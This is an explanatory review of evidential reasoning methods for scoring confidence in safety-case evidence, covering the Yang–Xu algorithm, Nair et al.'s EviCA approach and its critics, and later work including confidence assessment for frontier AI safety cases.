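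Dempster's rule without weights would instead put all the mass for the first pair on "Absolutely". The assessor is certain of "Absolutely" on the second question, so the 0.8 on "Yes" from the first is all conflict. The rule discards it and rescales the remaining 0.2 to 1. In the Yang–Xu algorithm, one fully confident answer can't override the other like this when the weights are equal, because each answer commits only half of its mass.

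Yang and colleagues make the same comparison with the numbers from Zadeh's two doctors. Dempster's rule made the brain tumour certain. With equal weights, the Yang–Xu algorithm gives it a belief of 0.01 and gives each doctor's preferred diagnosis 0.495. This is much more sensible, but the combined doubt is zero even though the doctors almost completely disagree. Doubt in this algorithm comes only from the assessor's stated lack of confidence. Disagreement appears in the spread of belief over the grades, so a reader who looks only at the doubt figure will miss it.

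### Grouping and repetition

The hazard-log calculation has two levels, and the levels affect the answer. If the assessor skips independence and competence and combines all four answers at once, with weights of 0.25, the result is slightly different:

| | Maybe | Yes | Absolutely | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs, then combined | 0.099 | 0.452 | 0.281 | 0.168 |
| All four at once | 0.111 | 0.438 | 0.259 | 0.192 |
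| Plain average | 0.125 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.225 |

Each question counts for a quarter of the total in every row, so the plain average is the same with or without the pairs. The algorithm's result changes because it rescales each group's result before giving it a new weight. The differences here are too small to matter for a decision, but they mean that scores from differently organised checklists can't be compared to the second decimal place.

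Repeating an answer also changes the result. If an assessor answers "Yes" with 80% confidence and then enters the same answer again as a second, equally weighted factor, belief in "Yes" rises from 0.8 to 0.853, even though there is no new evidence. Huynh and colleagues point out that the algorithm still relies on the independence assumption behind Dempster's rule, and that assessors rarely verify it. The effect is limited because the weights must add up to 1. However often the assessor repeats the answer, belief in "Yes" stays below about 0.87, whereas under Dempster's rule without weights it would approach 1.

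### The utility interval

A distribution over five grades is awkward to compare with another one. Yang and Xu therefore give each grade a utility $u(H_n)$, a number from 0 for the worst grade to 1 for the best. Without doubt, the overall score is just the average utility. With doubt, they calculate the score twice, once as if all the doubt belonged to the worst grade and once as if it all belonged to the best:

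$$u_{\min}=(\beta_1+\beta_D)\,u(H_1)+\sum_{n=2}^{N}\beta_n\,u(H_n)$$

$$u_{\max}=\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}\beta_n\,u(H_n)+(\beta_N+\beta_D)\,u(H_N).$$

If nobody has estimated the utilities, they suggest equal spacing, which for five grades means 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The hazard log then scores

$$u_{\min}=0.099\times0.5+0.452\times0.75+0.281\times1\approx0.67,$$

and adding the 0.168 of doubt gives $u_{\max}\approx0.84$. The width of the interval is the doubt. One item is clearly better than another only if its minimum is at least as high as the other's maximum. When the intervals overlap, Yang and Xu also offer the midpoint, which is about 0.75 here.

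The interval doesn't cover uncertainty about the weights or the utilities. An assessor who values "Maybe" at 0.7 and "Yes" at 0.9 would get 0.76 to 0.93 from the same answers. Yang and colleagues accept that precise utilities are often hard to justify. They propose letting the values vary within limits and checking whether one option ranks above another for every permitted set of values. This works for ranking options, but it is less useful to a reviewer who has to decide whether a single hazard log is good enough.

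### The four axioms

The 2002 revision was meant to satisfy four conditions, which Yang and Xu call synthesis axioms and regard as requirements for any rational way of combining assessments:

1. **Independence:** if the assessor puts no belief on a grade for any factor, the combined belief in that grade is zero.
2. **Consensus:** if the assessor puts full belief on the same grade for every factor, the combined belief is entirely on that grade.
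3. **Completeness:** if the assessor has no doubt about any factor and uses only grades from a certain set, the combined belief is entirely within that set.
4. **Incompleteness:** if the assessor has doubt about any factor, some doubt remains in the result.

"Independence" here has nothing to do with independent sources. The 1994 version satisfies only this first axiom exactly.

Nair and colleagues mention the axioms as a merit of the algorithm. Graydon and Holloway object that other rules satisfy them too, including averaging and taking the lowest belief in each grade. They are right about averaging, and Huynh and colleagues had already shown in 2006 that weighted averages satisfy the axioms. Averaging never creates belief in a grade that nobody chose, and it keeps some doubt whenever there is doubt about a factor with a positive weight.

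The grade-by-grade minimum fails the third axiom. If one answer is "Yes" and the other is "Absolutely", both with full confidence, the lowest belief in each grade is 0 and all the belief becomes doubt. The minimum also fails the narrower version of the axiom that Huynh and colleagues write in symbols, which applies only when every factor has some belief in every grade of the set. For example, beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 for one factor and 0.3 and 0.7 for the other have minimums of 0.3 and 0.5, which leaves 0.2 unassigned.

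The average is the obvious alternative to the Yang–Xu algorithm and also satisfies the axioms, so they give no reason to prefer the algorithm to it, even if another method fails them. A case for the algorithm has to rest on where its results differ from an average, and the main difference is that it favours the majority and the heavier weights. If three of four equally weighted answers are "Yes" and one is "Absolutely", all with full confidence, the algorithm gives "Yes" 0.804, while an average gives it 0.75.

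The effect is much stronger with unequal weights. When Yang and colleagues give the two doctors' opinions weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the diagnosis favoured by the second doctor gets a belief of only 0.058, whereas an average would give it 0.198. For two fully confident answers that disagree, the combined beliefs are proportional to the squares of the weights. An assessor who gives a factor a weight of 0.2 probably expects it to count for a fifth of the result, but a very bad answer on that factor will barely affect it.

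### Criticism and later versions

Huynh and colleagues split the algorithm into two operations, one that applies the weights and one that combines the results, and tried alternatives for the second. One alternative uses Yager's rule, which counts conflict as uncertainty. After their rescaling, the two independence answers from the hazard log would give 0.267 for "Yes", 0.4 for "Absolutely" and 0.333 for doubt. The doubt is more than three times as high as before because "Yes" and "Absolutely" now count as a disagreement.

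They prove that this alternative satisfies all four axioms, but the proof depends on their narrower third axiom. The alternative fails the version given in words above, in the same case as the minimum does, because full confidence in "Yes" and in "Absolutely" gives one third to each grade and one third to doubt. Whether that is a fault depends on whether neighbouring grades for two different factors contradict each other. For the hazard log they don't, because a team can be very independent and only fairly competent.

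Jiao and Geng question the axioms. They distinguish the importance of a factor, which reflects the decision maker's priorities, from its reliability, which is how well the source can judge it. They prove that the 2002 algorithm treats weights as importance and that the 1994 algorithm treats them as reliability. In their example, an expert rates all three aspects of a motorcycle's brakes as excellent but is poor at judging how the brakes feel. The consensus axiom requires the conclusion that the brakes are certainly excellent, which would be wrong in this case. On this view, the 1994 algorithm's 0.75 for two unanimous answers is reasonable if the weights represent reliability.

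They also cite an empirical test by Ian Durbach in which evaluations frequently violated the axioms, and they attribute this to reliability playing a part in the test. Their extended algorithm reduces each assessment first for reliability and then for importance.

This criticism is weaker for the hazard log, because an answer of "Yes" with 80% confidence already has the form of a reliability discount, with 0.8 assigned to "Yes" and the remaining 0.2 to doubt. An assessor who knows little about a factor can state a lower confidence. A separate reliability figure would be more useful when somebody else has to judge how good the assessor is.

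Yang and Xu added reliability themselves in 2013, in a more general "evidential reasoning rule" that gives each piece of evidence both a weight and a reliability. *证据推理规则的性质研究及方法修正*, a Chinese paper on the rule's properties, argues that the rule represents weight and reliability unreasonably and proposes a modified version that still satisfies the four axioms.

Yang and Xu published the latest version, "maximum likelihood evidential reasoning", in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2025, according to Yang's publication list, *Professor Jian-Bo Yang*. This version derives the evidence from data and measures how strongly pairs of items depend on each other, so it no longer has to assume independence. To use it on hazard logs, a reviewer would need records of many earlier logs and of how trustworthy each one turned out to be.

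## Nair et al.: scoring the evidence behind a claim

Ayoub and colleagues' calculation starts with a score for each item of evidence, but they mostly leave the reviewer to decide that score. Nair and colleagues offer a procedure for producing it. An assessor answers a questionnaire about an item, such as a hazard log, and the Yang–Xu algorithm turns the answers into a score.

The approach grew out of research on software quality. Walkinshaw's *Using Evidential Reasoning to Make Qualified Predictions of Software Quality* (2013) applied the algorithm to qualities such as maintainability, which people judge from lower-level facts that may be missing or open to interpretation. In September 2014, Nair, Walkinshaw and Kelly proposed using it on safety cases in a short workshop paper. Their plan then, as quoted by Graydon and Holloway, was to carry the scores up through the whole argument to an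 assessment of the system. The technical report of November 2014 scores only individual items of evidence. Nair and colleagues presented the final version in 2015 at ISSRE, a conference on software reliability, with the same hazard-log example and a larger survey.

### The confidence argument pattern

The questionnaire follows a template for a confidence argument, drawn in GSN with blanks to fill in. The template's top goal is "There is … confidence in the …", where the first blank takes a grade from Very Low to Very High and the second takes the name of the evidence. Two goals support it, one that the evidence is trustworthy (free from flaws) and one that it is appropriate (suited to the claim). A hazard log that a careful team compiled with good tools is trustworthy, but it would be poor evidence that the brakes work.

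| | Factor | What the assessor judges |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthiness** | Personnel | Past knowledge of such evidence, competence, independence, experience in the field |
| | Process | Earlier use, clear definition, peer review |
| | Tools | Use within the limits of their qualification, and qualification under the relevant safety standard |
| | Content | The format that the standard requires, and the structure expected of such a document |
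| | Past use | Whether the evidence has served in a similar context before |
| **Appropriateness** | Role | Whether this type of evidence can do the job that the argument gives it |
| | Intent | Whether this particular item does the job |

Graydon and Holloway approve of judging evidence against a particular claim, because the same document can support one claim well and another badly.

The factors come from interviews with safety experts. Experienced assessors often formed an overall opinion of the evidence first, and the interviewers learned their reasons by asking further questions. Nair et al. built a first version of the pattern from those reasons and compared it with 16 checklists from the aerospace, avionics, railway and defence industries. They added three factors from the checklists: the limits on a tool's qualification, the document format and the expected structure. Nair et al.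 don't claim the list is complete, and users can add their own factors.

The reasons people give for an opinion are not always what led them to it. The pattern is therefore a good record of what assessors say persuades them, but the interviews can't show which factors distinguish reliable from unreliable evidence.

### From answers to a score

As in the hazard-log example, each answer is one grade with a confidence figure, and the difference between that figure and 100% counts as doubt. An assessor who knows nothing about the matter can enter 0%. Nair and colleagues see this as an advantage over Bayesian networks, which need prior probabilities that are hard to obtain.

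The form is quick to fill in but less expressive than the algorithm, which would let an assessor put half of the belief on "Maybe" and half on "Yes". With equally spaced utilities, that opinion scores exactly 0.625. The form accepts only one grade, so the assessor might enter "Yes" at 50%. The other half becomes doubt, which could fall on any grade, including "Definitely not", so the score is an interval from 0.375 to 0.875.

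Nair et al. also built a prototype tool called EviCA (Evidence Confidence Assessor), a plug-in for the programming environment Eclipse. Users draw the safety argument in GSN and double-click the black rectangle between a goal and its evidence to open the tree of factors. The factors have equal weights unless users change them. Users can type in questions or import a checklist from Excel, and can attach files to an answer, such as an engineer's CV.

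The tool then draws the confidence argument, calculates the scores and writes a grade into every goal. It colours each goal to show how confident the assessor is in the assessment and adds a bar chart of the beliefs with the doubt in red. The assessor still has to supply the judgements and decide whether equal weights make sense.

### The wrong median

The hazard-log example ends with a belief of 0.099 in Medium, 0.452 in High and 0.281 in Very High, and a doubt of 0.168. To convert these numbers into a verbal rating, Nair and colleagues use the median, which they give as 0.099, the belief in Medium. They conclude that the assessor has Medium confidence in the log's trustworthiness.

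This is a mistake. The number 0.099 is in the middle when the five beliefs are sorted by size (0, 0, 0.099, 0.281, 0.452), but that isn't the median of a distribution over grades. The median grade is the one at which the running total of belief, starting from the lowest grade, reaches one half. Here it is High, wherever the doubt belongs:

| Running total | Up to Medium | Up to High |
|---|---|---|
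| All doubt counted as Very Low | 0.267 | 0.719 |
| All doubt counted as Very High | 0.099 | 0.551 |

The passage also appears in the 2015 paper, where Graydon and Holloway noticed the problem. They read the rule as taking the middle entry in the list of grades and point out that it would then return Medium whatever the assessor answered. Sorting the beliefs by size can be even worse. With beliefs of 0.1 in Very Low, 0.2 in High and 0.7 in Very High, the middle value is 0.1, so the label would be Very Low.

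Nair et al. also misreport the assessor's confidence in the assessment in this example. They reuse the 0.099, read it as 9.9%, and rate this confidence Very Low. But earlier in the same technical report, they say the sum of the beliefs measures this confidence. That sum is 0.832, which is Very High on their scale. Even the plain average of the four stated confidences, 77.5%, would count as High.

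The published summary therefore describes an assessor who has Medium confidence in the log and hardly trusts the judgement, when the numbers show High confidence and fairly little doubt. The calculation behind the labels is correct, and a reader who looked at the bar chart would not be misled. Graydon and Holloway checked the arithmetic in a spreadsheet because EviCA's developers declined their request for access. The review therefore can't show whether the software chooses its labels in the same way.

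### What the surveys measured

Nair and colleagues evaluated their approach with the Technology Acceptance Model, which measures whether people find a technology useful and easy to use and whether they intend to use it. They invited experts they knew and advertised on LinkedIn. Participants watched a presentation and a video of the tool, then answered seven questions about them.

Nine people took part in the 2014 survey, all with more than two years of experience in safety assurance. Six agreed that the approach would lead to more accurate assessments, although the percentages in the chart for that question add up to 111. Seven would use the approach if their organisation offered it. All nine found the results easy to interpret, even though the worked example contains mistakes.

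Graydon and Holloway report that 4 of the 21 participants in the 2015 survey strongly agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, 9 agreed and 8 were neutral. They object that survey participants tend to give the answers they think the researchers want, and that the papers describe no measures against this. They also doubt that the participants could know whether the method is accurate, since nobody had given them any data on it. The surveys are reasonable evidence that some practitioners like the approach. Testing its accuracy would require comparing its scores with how good the evidence turned out to be.

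### Two incompetent engineers

Graydon and Holloway built their counterexample from the four hazard-log questions. One engineer compiles the log and another verifies it, and both have a long history of incompetence. They work independently, and their manager has documented that they do. There are also records of their training, and information showing that their competency is poor. An assessor could answer "Absolutely" to all four questions with full confidence, and the log would get the highest possible score.

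A fair defence of the algorithm is that better questions would fix this. The checklist question is whether information on competency *exists*, but the claim that matters, which the pattern contains, is that the people are competent to produce the evidence. A direct question about that would reveal the problem. However, the faulty question comes from a railway checklist in practical use, and importing such checklists is one of EviCA's main features.

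Better questions would also not be enough with the default weights. Suppose the assessor answers "Definitely not" to a direct question about competence and "Absolutely" to everything else, with full confidence throughout. Competence is one of four personnel factors, personnel is one of five trustworthiness factors, and trustworthiness is half of the total, so competence has a share of 1/40. The algorithm reduces its influence further because it favours the majority at each level:

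| Belief in the lowest grade | Personnel | Trustworthiness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst answer on competence only | 0.196 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Worst answer on all four personnel factors | 1.000 | 0.148 | 0.052 |

In the first case, the belief that the log deserves the highest grade is still 0.992. It is 0.948 even when every answer about the personnel is as bad as possible. Graydon and Holloway found the same weakness in Ayoub et al.'s averaging over hazards. Giving competence a larger weight would help, but the assessor would have to do the same for every other factor that could ruin the evidence by itself, and the weights have to add up to 1.

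### Workload, weights and thresholds

Graydon and Holloway count at least 51 GSN elements in a completed confidence argument, and the method needs a separate argument for every use of evidence in the safety argument. A large safety case may cite evidence thousands of times. EviCA can draw the diagrams, but people still have to answer the questions. The pattern has 14 claims at its lowest level, so even with one question per claim, a safety case with 100 citations needs 1,400 answers, each with its own confidence figure.

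Reusing answers would save some of this work, since the same team and tools often produce many documents. The 2015 paper lists the fatigue of answering the questionnaire as a problem for future work. Graydon and Holloway also ask why anyone needs the diagram if the score captures the assessor's confidence. One answer is that the diagram lets a second reviewer find the reasons behind a low score, as Nair and colleagues intend.

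The papers do not explain how to choose the weights or how high a score must be for a claim to be accepted. Nešić and colleagues say the usual idea behind such methods, including Ayoub et al.'s, is to accept a claim once the calculated belief passes a preset threshold. Without a threshold, a reader can't tell whether 80% confidence in a hazard log is enough. The lack of a threshold also makes the method hard to test, because no score would clearly lead to a wrong decision.

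### Tests that would help

Graydon and Holloway accept that these techniques may have some value despite their flaws, and suggest three ways to find out:

1. **Repeatability.** Give several typical assessors the same argument and see whether they get similar results. Agreement would not prove accuracy, since a technique that always reported medium confidence would pass. On their reading of the median rule, Nair et al.'s labels would pass for exactly this reason.
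2. **Stability across equivalent arguments.** Ask several people to write a safety argument for the same system. Their arguments will differ, but if all are acceptable, the confidence scores should be similar.
3. **Prediction of accidents.** Compile a historical record and check whether systems with higher scores had fewer accidents and incidents. This is the most informative test and the hardest to run, because accidents are rare and safety arguments are usually confidential.

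The third test can be adapted to scores of single items. Researchers could have assessors score hazard logs from finished projects without knowing the outcome, then check whether the low-scoring logs were the ones that had missed hazards. This version is easier because missed hazards are much more common than accidents.

### How researchers see the methods now

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, cite Nair et al.'s work among the quantitative approaches that Graydon and Holloway criticised, but take no position on the merits of these approaches. Their own concern is that a number does not show how somebody arrived at it, so a well-founded 0.8 and a guess of 0.8 look the same in a calculation. Nair et al.'s doubt figure partly addresses this concern, but the assessor has to supply that number too.

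Hafver et al. use three labels instead of numbers. An assessor marks a claim as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and otherwise as uncertain. Strong knowledge requires evidence that points clearly in one direction, an uncontroversial interpretation, a trusted source and a recognised method. The last two criteria overlap heavily with Nair et al.'s questions about personnel and process, but Hafver et al. require every criterion to be met. If the incompetent engineers' log is the only support for a claim, that claim is uncertain, and so is every claim that depends on it.

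The drawback is that one uncertain claim can make the top claim uncertain, however strong the rest of the case is. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should approve an argument with unresolved uncertainties. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, also argue that no single measurement can express confidence. In addition to the soundness check that must come before any calculation, they want reviewers to weigh the risks left by doubts that cannot be resolved.

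Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 rules for calculating probabilities include the weighted average that Ayoub et al.'s method uses. For independent evidence about the same claim, they multiply the doubts. If testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and the confidence is 99.5%. Dempster's rule gives the same answer when neither source has any mass on "insufficient".

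Nair et al. also ask for a separate judgement of whether the two sources are independent and adequate, and multiply the combined confidence by it. With 90% confidence that they are, the result is just under 90%. This addresses the independence problem openly, but it looks too harsh, because testing alone gave 95%. Under their own rule for completely overlapping evidence, the result would be the higher of the two sources' figures.

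Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier rules, which multiply confidences or add up doubts, to part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. Each of the part's seven components needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. Barrett et al. doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about uncertain future events, but they found that trying to produce the estimates can improve the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby have since dropped the rules for general use but keep them for arguments in which every step has to succeed. Their example, taken from Barrett et al., is a developer who has to detect a new kind of attack and complete further steps to withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week.
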